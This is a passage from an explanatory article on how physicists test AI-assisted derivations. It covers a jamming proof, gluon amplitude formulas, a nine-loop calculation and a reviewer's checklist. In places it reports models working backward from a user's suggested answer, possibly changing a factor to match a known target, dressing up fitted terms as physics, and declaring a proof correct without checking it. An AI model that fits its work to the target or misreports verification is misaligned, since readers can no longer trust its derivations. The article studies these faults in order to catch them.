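The marginal-stability condition is D = 2N, so the left side is zero. Then either a + b = 1 or K = 0, and ruling out K = 0 completes the proof.

### An argument that works at the top and fails at the bottom

Since p is positive, K is positive if f stays between 0 and 1 and is strictly between them somewhere. Plotting a computer solution shows that f meets these conditions but doesn't prove it.

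Suppose f rose above 1, say to a peak of 1.1. At a peak, f′ is zero and f″ cannot be positive. But the equation for f reduces there to (c/2)f″ = −c × 1.1 × (−0.1) = 0.11c, which is positive. This contradiction shows that f never exceeds 1.

The same argument does not show that f stays above 0. Suppose that f had a lowest point of −0.1. There f″ cannot be negative, and the equation gives (c/2)f″ = −c × (−0.1) × 1.1 = +0.11c again. A positive f″ is consistent with a lowest point, so there is no contradiction. The argument has to fail, because the equation for J has other solutions in which f becomes negative.

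Parisi and Zamponi describe this failure in a short subsection but don't say whether one of Claude's drafts had contained it. Calculating a + b could not have exposed such a mistake, because f does stay above 0 for the physical solution and the sum would still have come out as 1. A reader can find it by working out the sign at the lowest point instead of trusting the word "same".

The valid argument starts from the full hierarchy, before it is reduced to the single variable t. There, f is the limit of a function F that also depends on the level y. F obeys a version of the Fisher-KPP equation, which biologists use to describe how an advantageous gene spreads, and F behaves like the fraction of the population that carries the gene. At the deepest level of the hierarchy, F is 1 for spheres in contact and 0 for the rest. Moving up through the levels can mix these values but cannot push F below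 0 or above 1, so its limit f also stays in that range. Because f passes continuously from 1 to 0, it takes values in between, so K is positive and a + b = 1.

### What the proof takes for granted

Parisi and Zamponi start from the 2014 theory's equations for J and p, its formula for b and its marginal-stability condition. They also keep its assumptions that the hierarchical solution exists and that F approaches a limit of the expected form at large y. The 2014 calculations support both assumptions numerically, but nobody has proved them rigorously. Mathematicians have proved the corresponding existence result for a related model of disordered magnets.

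The paper describes its result as showing that Wyart's notion of marginal stability is equivalent to the one in the infinite-dimensional theory. Its closing discussion more carefully states that the two agree on the exponents, but that it remains open whether the hierarchy of arrangements can be derived from Wyart's mechanical assumption.

### Why knowing the sum did no harm

Parisi and Zamponi asked Claude to prove that a + b = 1, and Claude very probably looked for steps that led to that result. The proof is still a derivation, because no step assumes that the sum is 1. The 1 in the final formula, (1 − a − b)K = 0, comes from b = (1 + c)/2, which the team had derived in 2014 without using the sum. If the prompt had claimed that a + b = 1.1, the same algebra would have produced the same formula and contradicted the prompt. A model could have reached 1.1 only by making a mistake or inserting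 a false step, as models do when they "prove" the false theorems in BrokenMath.

The proof does contain a free choice, the function ξ. Someone who knows the target can try one function after another until the integral gives something useful, and a model can do this quickly. A long search would weaken a numerical fit, but it doesn't weaken this proof, because the integral is zero for every permitted ξ. A bad choice still gives a true equation, though not a useful one. In Schwartz's collider project, by contrast, Claude's choice of which variations to leave out changed the uncertainty band itself.

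The relation between K, N and D holds for any trial value of c, including values where a + b is not 1. A sceptic can therefore set c = 0.5, solve for J and p numerically, and compare the two sides, neither of which is zero there. A wrong factor or a dropped term would make them disagree. The check is independent because knowing that a + b = 1 at the physical value of c does not help anyone pass it.

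The relation also explains a result outside the original conjecture. The physicists had found earlier, but never published, that a and b also add up to 1 for an unphysical solution in which p changes sign once. The same algebra applies to that solution if K is not zero, which the paper considers likely but does not prove. Koide's formula is still unexplained, so there is no known derivation to extend to a new case in this way.

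Knowing the answer in advance can also hide an error. Suppose the algebra had mistakenly produced 3N instead of 2N. The sum would then have exceeded 1, and comparing it with the numerical value would have exposed the error. But a model that knows the target might change the 3 to a 2 "for consistency", and the agreement would then no longer be a check on the algebra. A reader can verify the 2 without using the sum, because it comes from the derivative of f(1 − f), which is (1 − 2f)f′. Writing about the case in *L'AI dimostra un teorema. Ma è il matematico a spiegare perché funziona* (2026), the biologist Enrico Bucci makes the general point that a language model produces plausible sequences of symbols, which in mathematics other people can check step by step and accept as a proof if they are correct.

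## Particle-scattering formulas found by pattern and then checked

Parisi and Zamponi knew the number they wanted to prove, but theorists who study particle scattering often have to guess a whole formula, either by extending a pattern from small cases or by fitting unknown coefficients. Language models used both methods in 2026, and in each case physicists could test the result independently of how the model had found it.

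A *scattering amplitude* is a number that quantum theory assigns to a collision with given incoming and outgoing particles. The square of its size determines how probable that outcome is. Physicists usually calculate it by adding up Feynman diagrams, each representing one way the particles could interact. Diagrams without closed loops, called trees, give a first approximation. Diagrams with one loop, two loops and so on add finer corrections.

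The number of diagrams grows very fast with the number of gluons. Slides by McLeod list 4 tree diagrams when two gluons collide and produce two, 220 when they produce four, and 34,300 when they produce six. Yet the diagrams sometimes add up to a very short formula. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor guessed a one-term formula for a large class of amplitudes with any number of gluons. Frits Berends and Walter Giele proved it two years later with a recursion that builds larger amplitudes from smaller ones.

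### An amplitude that was supposed to be zero

Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, which describes its spin relative to its direction of motion. Parke and Taylor's formula covers amplitudes with two minus gluons. Physicists generally took the tree amplitude with only one minus gluon to be zero, based on a short argument. Every gluon has a polarisation, the direction in which its field oscillates, and the amplitude has to pair each polarisation with another or with a momentum. With one minus gluon among n gluons, physicists can choose the polarisations so that no two of them pair up. All n polarisations must then pair with momenta, but a tree diagram contains at most n − 2 momenta for them to pair with.

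Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, point out an exception. Choosing the polarisations this way requires dividing by ⟨1a⟩ for every other gluon a, so the argument fails where ⟨1a⟩ is zero. They study the "half-collinear" case, in which ⟨ij⟩ is zero for every pair of gluons but a companion quantity, [ij], is not. With real momenta in ordinary spacetime the two vanish together, so the half-collinear case requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions. No collider could produce it, but theorists are interested in it because it may reveal something about the structure of the theory.

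The five authors include Andrew Strominger of Harvard and two people who represent or work for OpenAI.

### Four cases and a conjecture

In the half-collinear case, what remains of each gluon's momentum is a pair of numbers (x, y), and the pairs for all the gluons add up to zero. For gluons i and j,

[ij] = yᵢxⱼ − xᵢyⱼ

and sg(i, j) is the sign of this quantity, +1 or −1. After removing some standard factors, the authors are left with a "stripped" amplitude that depends only on such signs. They worked out the cases up to six gluons by hand. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro then found much shorter forms for a special region called R₁, in which gluon 1 comes in and all the others go out. In terms of the pairs, x is negative for gluon 1 and positive for the rest.

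| Gluons | Any half-collinear momenta | Region R₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | sg(1, 2) | ½ [sg(1, 2) + sg(2, 3)] |
| 4 | ½ [sg(2, 3) sg(4, 1) + sg(1, 2) sg(3, 4)] | ¼ [sg(1, 2) + sg(2, 3)] [sg(3, 4) + sg(4, 1)] |
| 5 | 8 terms | 3 factors |
| 6 | 32 terms | 4 factors |

Here sg(1, 2+3) means the sign for gluon 1 and the sum of pairs 2 and 3. With four gluons it equals sg(4, 1), because the pairs add up to zero. After rewriting the other factors in the same way, GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured that for any number of gluons

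A(1…n) = product over m from 2 to n − 1 of ½ [sg(m, m+1) + sg(1, 2+…+m)]

The formula gives the amplitude as a product of factors, one for each cut between neighboring gluons m and m + 1 when the outgoing gluons are lined up in order. Each gluon has energy x and direction z = y/x. The factor is +1 if z falls across the cut and the energy-weighted average of z is higher on the left than on the right. It is −1 if z rises and the left average is lower, and 0 if z and the average change in opposite directions across the cut. The amplitude can therefore only be 1, 0 or −1.

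For example, suppose three outgoing gluons have equal energies and directions 1, 4 and 2. At the first cut, z rises from 1 to 4 and the averages are 1 and 3, which gives −1. At the second cut, z falls from 4 to 2 and the averages are 2.5 and 2, which gives +1. The amplitude is −1, and the general four-gluon formula in the table gives the same result.

The short formula is proved only for momenta in the region R₁, and it can give wrong answers outside it. For example, the pairs (1, 0), (−1, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 1) add up to zero but lie outside R₁, since gluons 1 and 3 have the same x. For these momenta the general formula gives the correct value, −1, while the short one gives 0.

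### If the work had stopped at six gluons

The conjecture came from four cases, and a pattern with that much support can fail at the next one. For example, suppose every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines meet at the same spot inside the circle. With one, two, three, four and five points, the circle is divided into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Continued doubling would give 32 regions for six points, but there are 31.

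The gluon pattern had better support than a pattern in a list of numbers, because each short formula had to agree with the long one for every choice of momenta in R₁. Earlier amplitudes had also led theorists to expect a product of this kind. Without a proof, the formula would have been established for three to six gluons and a plausible conjecture for seven or more. Ren and colleagues' judge would have classed the unproved formula as pattern guessing if a model had offered it as the solution to a benchmark problem.

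A calculation for seven gluons would have been an independent check, since nobody had used that case to find the formula. It would have tested the formula only for seven gluons, so the formula could still have failed for eight.

### Why the formula holds for every number of gluons

According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), an in-house OpenAI model that the team nicknamed "Super Chat" produced a proof after running for 12 hours. The team then spent a week analyzing the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

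The proof starts from the Berends–Giele recursion. To find the contribution of a run of consecutive gluons, one splits the run in two at every possible place and adds up the results:

F(1…m) = (1/p²) × sum over j of [1+…+j, (j+1)+…+m] F(1…j) F(j+1…m)

where p² is the square of the run's total momentum. Applying this repeatedly is equivalent to adding up all the Feynman diagrams. In the half-collinear case, Guevara and colleagues turn it into a sum over all ways of dividing the outgoing gluons into consecutive groups. The terms contain two kinds of product, V and V̄. For single gluons in R₁, V is nonzero only if the step and the averages disagree at every cut, and V̄ only if they agree at every cut.

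V is always zero in this region. The reason is an identity for the weighted spread of the directions:

sum of energy × (z − average)² = sum over cuts of (a positive number) × (step in z) × (right average − left average)

The left side is positive unless all the directions are equal, so at least one term on the right must be positive. The step and the averages therefore agree at one or more cuts, which makes V zero. In the example with directions 1, 4 and 2, the spread is 14/3 and the two cuts contribute 4 and 2/3.

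The same identity applies to groups of gluons, because their combined energies are also positive. Every term in the recursion that contains a group of two or more gluons therefore vanishes. The only remaining term, in which each gluon stands alone, equals V̄. Writing V̄ in terms of signs gives the conjectured product. No step uses the cases of three to six gluons or assumes the formula, so this is a derivation, and it holds for every n.

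The paper also tests the formula against properties that any such amplitude must have. One is that if a photon replaces gluon 1, the contributions from all its possible positions must add up to zero, because photons do not interact directly with gluons. With four particles, these contributions are the amplitudes for the outgoing orders 2-3-4, 3-4-2 and 4-2-3, which are −1, +1 and 0 for the directions in the example.

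Another test is Weinberg's soft theorem, which says that as a gluon's energy shrinks towards zero, the amplitude must reduce to the one without that gluon, multiplied by a known factor. For the last gluon, that factor is ½ [sg(n−1, n) + sg(n, 1)], which is exactly the last factor in the conjecture. A formula that gains one factor for each new gluon passes this version of the test almost automatically. The test is harder to pass for a gluon in the middle, since removing it changes the averages and merges two cuts into one. The formula passes there as well, but the proof from the recursion matters more, because the soft theorem only constrains the amplitude near zero energy and a formula that satisfies it could still be wrong elsewhere.

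The title of OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) is less exact than its summary, which states that GPT-5.2 proposed the formula and another model proved it. GPT-5.2 contributed a conjecture that turned out to be right. OpenAI's interest in the story has little bearing on whether the formula is correct, because a specialist can check the published argument, which is about two pages long, without trusting any model. A follow-up paper, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), extends the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

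### A challenge to reach nine loops

In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to work on amplitudes, dismissed earlier AI results in the field as student-level. His blog post *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026) lists problems that would impress him. One was to calculate the six-particle amplitude to nine loops, one more than the record, in N=4 super Yang–Mills theory, a highly symmetric relative of the theory of the strong force. The theory does not describe real particles, but theorists can take calculations much further in it than in realistic theories.

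Von Hippel expected the problem to need either a new idea or far more computing power than an academic can get. Two physicists at Anthropic gave it to Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available model, running in Claude Science, the company's system for scientific work. According to *Some HEP-TH News*, they had first asked Claude which of the problems it was most likely to solve, so its success can't be used to estimate its chances on the others.

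### Writing down the answer with unknown coefficients

The standard method for calculating this amplitude is to write down a general expression with unknown coefficients, called an *ansatz*, and use known properties of the amplitude to eliminate candidates until one remains. This method uses no Feynman diagrams. Von Hippel describes one such property in 4gravitons' *Hexagon Functions IV Steinmann Harder* (2016). When two of the particles nearly line up, the amplitude has to match a separate calculation, so theorists discard any candidate that does not.

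A related quantity, for two gluons that turn into a gluon and a Higgs boson in the same simplified theory, shows how this works on a small scale. Wilhelm (2024), in *Using Transformers to Compute Scattering Amplitudes*, writes it as a sum of "words" made from six letters, a to f. Each word stands for a repeated integral, and at L loops it has 2L letters. At one loop there are 36 possible words and so 36 unknown coefficients. The theory's general properties reduce them in four steps:

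- A word must begin with a, b or c and end with d, e or f, which leaves 9.
- The combinations ad, be and cf cannot occur, which leaves 6.
- Exchanging the gluons must not change the result, so all 6 coefficients are equal.
- One known limit fixes their common value at −2.

The result is −2 × (bd + ce + af + bf + cd + ae), which is the expression Wilhelm gives.

At nine loops there are about 100 trillion words of 18 letters, too many to assign each one an unknown. Theorists therefore first build a much smaller set of functions that already satisfy many of the constraints. *Six-Gluon Amplitudes in Planar N=4 Super-Yang-Mills Theory at Six and Seven Loops* (2019) used such a set for the six-particle amplitude. Through five loops, the constraints determined the answer uniquely.

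### When fitting gives the right answer

Von Hippel has called this approach "guesswork" on 4gravitons, and adds that it works remarkably well. It also looks a little like numerology. The regions in the circle make the difference clear. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 mislead anyone who guesses that the count doubles each time. But each line adds one region, each crossing adds one more, and a crossing is determined by four of the points. The count must therefore be a polynomial of degree at most four in the number of points n:

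c₀ + c₁n + c₂n² + c₃n³ + c₄n⁴

This has five unknown coefficients, and the same five numbers fix all of them. The result is (n⁴ − 6n³ + 23n² − 18n + 24)/24, which correctly gives 31 for six points.

The fit succeeds because the expression must contain the right answer and only one choice of coefficients satisfies the constraints. The true coefficients satisfy every true constraint, so that one choice must be the true one, and the searcher can't adjust it to improve the agreement. With the fine-structure constant, by contrast, nobody has reason to think the right formula is among the candidates being searched.

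Suppose someone wrongly assumes a polynomial of degree three. Fitting it to the first four numbers yields (n³ − 3n² + 8n)/6, but this formula gives 15 for the fifth number instead of 16. Surplus constraints therefore test whether the expression was general enough, but only if they are independent. A constraint that follows from the others holds automatically, so ten thousand equations that all restate the same symmetry test no more than one of them does.

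Theorists have good reasons to expect the six-particle amplitude to lie in the set of functions they use, but they have no complete proof for every number of loops. They rely on the surplus constraints to detect a failure. The argument is therefore slightly weaker than the one for the circle, but still far stronger than a fit that leaves no data to check it against.

### From 1.85 million unknowns to one solution

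ITHome's *Anthropic Claude 刷新物理学世界纪录*, a Chinese news report based on Anthropic's announcement, describes two calculations by Claude. One applied the method directly to the six-particle amplitude. The other followed the route used to reach eight loops in *An Eight Loop Amplitude via Antipodal Duality* (2023). That route first finds the simpler quantity involving the Higgs boson, then converts it into the amplitude using antipodal duality, a relation between the two that physicists had noticed in earlier results. The duality gives the amplitude only on a two-dimensional surface within the three-dimensional range of possible momenta, so other constraints must determine the rest.

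At nine loops, the second calculation began with 1.85 million unknowns, and its equations did not fit in the computer's memory. Claude used the duality to guess part of the answer, which, together with symmetries, cut the number of unknowns to 76,000. The remaining constraints left exactly one solution. Claude worked with whole numbers to avoid rounding errors and could repeat the arithmetic with different large primes to catch accidental results. The converted result has more than 30 billion terms on one surface, compared with 1.67 billion at eight loops.

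Guessing part of the answer is safe here only if the remaining equations could contradict the guess. If the duality had failed at nine loops, a system with more independent equations than unknowns would very probably have had no solution. The direct calculation is another safeguard because it does not depend on the duality. But the same model wrote the programs for both, and it could have misread a convention the same way in both.

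That made outside tests important. Lance Dixon, who had led the eight-loop work, confirmed the result after about two weeks of checks. His eight-loop amplitude had passed tests in several limits, including those of nearly aligned particles and very high energies, where other methods predict how the amplitude behaves. Dixon's group was well prepared to test a candidate because it had been training its own specialised models to predict higher loops. In May, the outline of a talk about that work, *AI for amplitudes* (Pagès, 2026), had already listed "solving loop 9".

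ITHome reports that Dixon also described Claude's result as a check on his earlier papers. A sign error in the published method or in a lower-loop result would probably have left the nine-loop equations without a solution.

### The cost, the payment and the other group

Von Hippel wrote about the result in a guest post on Anthropic's science blog, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, and Anthropic paid him for his time. In 4gravitons' *It Got to My Field*, he explains that he asked for the fee because he is a freelance writer, that the company could propose only light edits, and that he signed nothing, not even a confidentiality agreement. He says he has not seen the model's logs, but he found the story believable because it matched what he expected such systems to do and because other scientists could soon try similar problems with the same model.

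Because the logs are missing, the claim that Claude needed almost no guidance depends on Anthropic's account. The missing logs matter less for Dixon's tests, which apply to the final expression however Claude obtained it.

Each of the two calculations cost between $1,000 and $2,000 at ordinary customer prices, mostly for the language model. Running the programs for the direct calculation took 96 processors a week and cost only about $100. Von Hippel had been wrong about the need for a new technique, and now describes the problem as one with "a clear recipe, honed and explained over multiple papers". He notes that the company happened to pick a challenge that was particularly easy to verify.

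Another group got most of the result at about the same time. On 17 September, Song He and two colleagues from the Institute of Theoretical Physics in Beijing posted the core data for the six-particle amplitude from two to nine loops on Zenodo. They designed the calculation themselves and used GPT-6 to work out some of the constraints. Since they wrote their own programs, a term-by-term comparison of the overlapping data would catch errors in either group's code. The comparison would be a weaker test of the choice of functions if both groups took that choice from the same earlier papers.

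## How a reviewer can test an AI-assisted derivation

Lance Dixon could test Claude's nine-loop amplitude because his group had spent years on the same problem. A referee or supervisor who receives an AI-assisted derivation usually has only the manuscript and a few hours. The tests below are ordered from least to most effort, so a reviewer can stop once a derivation fails.

1. List the free choices and when the author or the model made each one.
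2. Ask whether the model had access to the target.
3. Find the step at which the number or formula enters.
4. Check units, limits and scale.
5. Change an assumption and see whether the result changes as it should.
6. Have someone derive the result afresh without the target.
7. Ask for a prediction that nobody used in building the result.

Suppose an author submits 4π³ + π² + π as an exact formula for the inverse fine-structure constant. Its value is 137.036304. The US standards institute NIST and the Particle Data Group's 2026 listing both give the measured value as 137.035999177 ± 0.000000021. The formula differs from this by about two parts in a million.

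The manuscript also contains an explanation written with a language model. It correctly states that 4π³ is the circumference of a unit circle times the surface volume of a four-dimensional unit ball, that π² is half that surface volume, and that π is the area of a unit disc.

### Tests that need only reading and questions

The author chose to build the formula from π, to add terms instead of multiplying them, to stop at the third power, to use the coefficients 4, 1 and 1, and to match the inverse of the constant instead of the constant itself. How surprising the match is depends on what else the author would have accepted. The counting rule for numerical matches gives these estimates:

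| Formulas the author might have tried | Number of formulas | Expected matches at least this close |
|---|---|---|
| aπ³ + bπ² + cπ, coefficients from 0 to 4 | 125 | 0.0005 |
| The same plus a whole number, all coefficients from −10 to 10 | 194,481 | 0.18 |
| The same plus a multiple of e | 4,084,101 | 3.8 |

The match would be a one-in-2,000 coincidence if the author had chosen the first family before trying any formulas. But if the author would have accepted a formula from the third family just as readily, several such matches should exist. The reviewer therefore needs to know when the author made each choice.

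Listing the choices made in a derivation would have exposed the false uncertainty band in Schwartz's collider project, but not the fault in Hsu's criterion for quantum theories, which tested for the wrong property. The author's list may also omit variants that the model discarded.

The reviewer then asks what the prompt, the attached files and any search results contained, and whether the model could have memorised the answer, as it certainly could have for the fine-structure constant. Checking the prompt would have given a reviewer reason to doubt the derivation in the cosine problem, where Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backward from the user's suggested answer. If the model had access to the target, agreement with it can't count as an independent check, but the derivation can still be good, as the jamming proof shows.

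A reviewer can find where each number enters a derivation by reading backward from the last line and checking which earlier line fixes its value. In the formula for the fine-structure constant, no earlier line fixes the coefficients 4, 1 and 1. The geometrical explanation gives each term a meaning but does not connect their sum to the strength of electromagnetism. If the measured value had been 140.178, the author could have offered 4π³ + π² + 2π and explained 2π as the circumference of a circle of radius 1.

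By reading backward, a reviewer can also see that the formal statement in the Lean "derivation" of three particle families already contained the 3. Reading backward is less useful when a formula has a respectable source but does not apply to the problem. To catch the wrong factorization formula in the collider project, a reviewer would have had to ask whether it applied to the C-parameter.

### Tests that need a short calculation

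A reviewer can rule out 4π³ + π² + π as a formula for the inverse fine-structure constant by comparing its error with the measurement uncertainty. The formula is off by 0.000305, or about two parts in a million. Physicists know the constant to 0.16 parts in a billion, so the error is about 14,500 standard errors. Checking units or limits can't rule the formula out, because it has no variables and both it and the constant are dimensionless.

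If the author replies that the formula is only approximate, the manuscript needs an argument for how large the error should be, and that argument must not use the measured value.

Checking limits would have caught the simplified formula in Claude's collider code. But checks of units and limits often leave a pure number undetermined. In the blackbody example, both 2π⁵/15 and 13π would pass.

A reviewer can test whether a result depends on its supposed inputs by changing an assumption. For example, the reviewer can ask for the blackbody calculation in two spatial dimensions. Someone who started from Planck's law can repeat the calculation with x² in place of x³ in the integral, and will find that the radiated power grows as T³ instead of T⁴. This isn't possible if the original answer came only from matching the number 40.80, because there is no calculation to repeat.

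The formula 4π³ + π² + π cannot pass such a test, because it is a fixed number and the fine-structure constant changes with energy. The same test shows the problem with Hsu's criterion, since a theory without the nonlinearity but with the nonlocality still fails. Some benchmarks now include problems of this kind. *PHYRD* has 63 problems in which a model must reproduce a published derivation and 43 in which it must carry out an analysis under modified conditions.

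The reviewer has to know at least roughly how the result should change. The reviewer can also miss a wrong constant factor, because it cancels in the ratio of the new result to the old one.

### Tests that need new work

A reviewer can ask a colleague or a new model session to derive the answer afresh, giving them the assumptions and the question but not the draft, the target result or the earlier conversation. If the answer is well known, the reviewer can change a convention or a parameter so that the remembered answer will be wrong.

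For 4π³ + π² + π, a reviewer has no assumptions to give someone for a fresh derivation. The instruction "add up the volumes of some spheres" does not specify which spheres to use or how many times to count each one. In the collider project, a fresh derivation corrected the jet function. But several models can share a mistake, as they did in that project, so their agreement does not prove that a result is correct.

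A prediction is useful if it could fail and nobody used it to build the result. Testing it may take years, as it did for Koide, who waited a decade for a precise enough measurement of the tau mass. If the test is a calculation, it may take minutes, as with the numerical check on the relation in the jamming proof.

The expression 4π³ + π² + π predicts only further digits of the constant it was chosen to match, and those digits are wrong. Even a successful prediction does not supply a derivation's missing steps. Koide's formula is an example.

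### What a correction term buys

An author who learns of the discrepancy of 14,500 standard errors may add a small correction, most simply by subtracting 1/N for some whole number N. The table shows the best N for the current measured value and for the previous recommended value, which had the same uncertainty.

| Recommended value | Best correction | Corrected formula | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
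| 137.035999084 (2018) | −1/3282 | 137.0359990836 | 0.02 standard errors |
| 137.035999177 (2022) | −1/3283 | 137.0359991764 | 0.03 standard errors |

Both formulas look impressive, but at most one can be exact. Such fits are easy to find because raising N by one changes the result by only 4.4 standard errors. Whatever the measured value, there was about a 90% chance that some whole number N would bring the result within two standard errors of it.

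Measurement could refute the original formula. With the correction, the formula fits almost any measurement, so its agreement is much weaker evidence. In Good's terms, the correction improves the agreement by about four digits, which is as many as it takes to write 3283.

A formula published with the 1/3282 correction would have failed its next test, the 2022 revision of the recommended values. New data on the fine-structure constant had one of the largest effects on that revision, according to the BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures. The formula's result was 4.4 standard errors from the revised value, but the author could then have changed 3282 to 3283.

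A model can easily make such a term sound physical. Subtracting α/24 and calling it "the leading radiative correction" cuts the discrepancy from 14,500 standard errors to about 26, and a "second-order" term could remove the rest. But no calculation produced the 24, and the formula now contains α, which it was supposed to determine. A reader can confirm a legitimate correction, such as the factor of two for the polarisations of light, without knowing the size of the discrepancy.

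Published formulas show the same pattern. *Determination of the Fine Structure Constant by π* (Anastassov, 1997) offered a formula that differed from the value measured at the time by about a sixtieth of the measurement's uncertainty. Agreement that close adds little, because the measurement could not have distinguished the formula from one with an error 30 times larger. *The fine structure constant and numerical alchemy* (Dattoli, 2010) built a formula from π and 137 that matched the measured value to the last significant digit. But 137 already supplies the first three digits, and Dattoli said the formula had no physical motivation.

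### Step-by-step checking with computer algebra

Software can do some of the reviewer's work. In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) built an automatic step checker and tried it on graduate and research problems from TPBench, a set of 57 problems in high-energy theory and cosmology.

For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions. The team turned each final formula into a program, ran it on five test inputs and kept one solution from every group that gave identical outputs. An agent using the same model checked each remaining solution ten times. For each calculation, it wrote a script in SymPy, a computer algebra program, and compared the output with the corresponding line in the solution. Each check ended with a verdict of right or wrong, and the solution with the best average won. If several tied, the model compared them in pairs.

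| Way of choosing an answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 4 (14 problems) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 5 (11 problems) | o4-mini-high, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, on average | 63.3% | 29.3% | 21.1% |
| Model judges whole solutions | 71.4% | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| Most common answer | 78.6% | 36.4% | 27.3% |
| Step checking with SymPy | 71.4% | 54.5% | 36.4% |
| At least one of the 50 is right | 85.7% | 63.6% | 54.5% |

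On the 11 research problems at level 5, step checking brought Gemini 2.5 Pro close to the best score possible with those 50 solutions. It solved six problems, compared with four when choosing the most common answer. That is a small sample, however, and at level 4 step checking solved one fewer than choosing the most common answer. Asking the model for an overall verdict on each solution did not help at level 5, so the improvement there probably came from checking individual steps.

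*Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* reports that an agent that checked solutions divided each one into 8.2 steps on average and ran a script for 83% of the steps. In a cosmology problem, it found an integral that was wrong by a factor of σ, the width of a bell curve. It could not reliably check general tensor calculations or advanced path integrals, which are common in gravity and quantum field theory, and it sometimes penalised correct steps because it could not check them. It could only partly check approximations and limits, where a term dropped to improve agreement is often hidden.

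The experiment measured only how often the selected answer was right, so it doesn't show how often the derivation was sound. SymPy would confirm every calculation in the geometrical explanation of 4π³ + π² + π, but a reviewer would still have to ask why those volumes should be added together.

### Worked examples and a correct factor of ½

In *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics*, Hell and Thiele (2026) let Claude Opus 4.6 use Maple, a commercial computer algebra program, while it solved nine problems about small ripples in the universe under modified theories of gravity. The model had to find which ripples can move independently and the equation governing them. Eight problems were new, so it could not recall their answers.

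Each problem was run once with each of four kinds of background material to compare them. A token is a word fragment, and a round is one exchange with Maple.

| Material supplied | Length in tokens | Problems passed | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten worked examples | 60,000 | 5 of 9 | 56 |
| Three varied examples | 18,000 | 5 of 9 | Similar |
| Three examples tailored to earlier mistakes | 24,000 | 7 of 9 | 47 |
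| General instructions without code | 2,000 | 3 of 9 | 67 |

Hell and Thiele conclude that worked examples are essential and put the model at the level of a first-year graduate student. The score of seven warrants some caution, because they wrote the tailored material after seeing the model fail on the same nine problems. One added note explained the term "flat background", which the model had misread. Testing the model on new problems would show how much of the improvement carries over.

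Maple did the algebra correctly, but the model sometimes gave it the wrong problem by leaving out constraints when simplifying equations or omitting the perturbation of one of the fields. In one run, the model solved a problem correctly in flat space but treated the result as too trivial and switched to an expanding universe, which made its final answer wrong.

The grading rules also allowed a correct answer to pass without a complete derivation. The ripples move through a smooth universe that has to obey its own equations. If the model's derivation left out those equations but its answer was right, it still passed. At least five of the 20 passes were of this kind. Hell and Thiele warn that the same omission could easily have produced a wrong answer in a more complicated problem.

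In one of those five runs, the final summary contained a correct factor of ½ that was missing from the expression the model had derived earlier. Comparing the summary with an answer key would not reveal this, but a reviewer who traced the ½ back through the derivation would find that no step produced it.

### When the answer key is wrong

The answer a reviewer checks against can also be wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists attributed 148 of 152 apparent errors to the benchmark or its grading program. In one case, the program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the same value written as √6P/18.

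The team corrected or removed faulty questions and tested the models again. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. On CritPt, a set of research-level questions, it rose from 32.3% to 87.5%, though the 87.5% covers 54 questions instead of 70. For four of the benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time in a separate run. They would therefore have missed questions where the model gave the same wrong answer as the answer key.

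Given these scores, a current model has a good chance of solving a well-stated problem without seeing the target, so a fresh derivation is more useful than it was in 2025. If the model's answer disagrees with the expected one, the reviewer should check both answers. But the study graded only final answers, so a high score does not show that the model derived them.

### The cost of checking

Even with good tools, a reviewer has to read the argument. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that proofs written by a language model are harder to check than proofs written by people. Mathematicians often judge a colleague's proof by its main idea and by whether its methods suit the problem, and they know where people tend to make mistakes. A model can make a mistake anywhere, even in a routine passage that no competent author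 would get wrong, and its fluent style can hide the mistake.

Tanswell and Berg expect checking to get harder as models improve, because people find it difficult to stay alert for rare errors. They acknowledge that their claim about human error detection is empirical and too general to test directly. They think a proof assistant would not fully solve the problem if a language model also translates the proof into formal code.

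A draft that is harder to check can end up with fewer undetected errors. Suppose an older model's draft contains ten errors and the reviewer finds eight. A newer model's draft contains one error, and a less attentive reviewer has a one-in-three chance of finding it. After review, the older draft has two errors left and the newer draft has an average of about 0.7. The total number of undetected errors could still rise if people use the newer model to write many more papers.

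Bui-Thanh (2026), in *The AI Research Assistant*, describes checking two students' work on the error in a numerical integration method. He asked an AI system to verify one of their proofs, and it replied that the proof was "rigorous and correct!", which made him suspicious. He then asked it to check the algebra of every step, and the detailed answer greatly sped up his review.

The model also tested the students' conjectured general formula for n = 3 and found that it was wrong. Bui-Thanh noticed that the model's replacement lacked some factorials, and a second system gave the right formula. He knew the subject well and still verified everything himself, so his experience does not show that a less expert reviewer would save time safely.

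The two views are compatible. A model can quickly produce a counterexample, a numerical value or a missing line of algebra, and a person can often confirm it faster than they could have found it. A verdict without any of these gives the person nothing to confirm. As in Schwartz's project, models have made checks much easier to run, but choosing the right check still takes expertise.

### What authors should disclose

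Several of the tests depend on information that only the author has. A useful disclosure would include:

- the model and version, the tools it used and the prompts
- whether the prompts or files contained the target
- the alternatives and failed attempts, with the reason for rejecting each one
- whether the author found the result or the argument first
- which steps a person checked, and how

A complete transcript is valuable but may be too long to read. Parisi and Zamponi's conversation was short enough to read in full, but Schwartz's project contained more than 50,000 messages. For a project of that size, the paper needs a short account of the important choices, with the transcript available so that readers can check the account. Strumia's paper on lepton masses gives such an account of its search in a few sentences.

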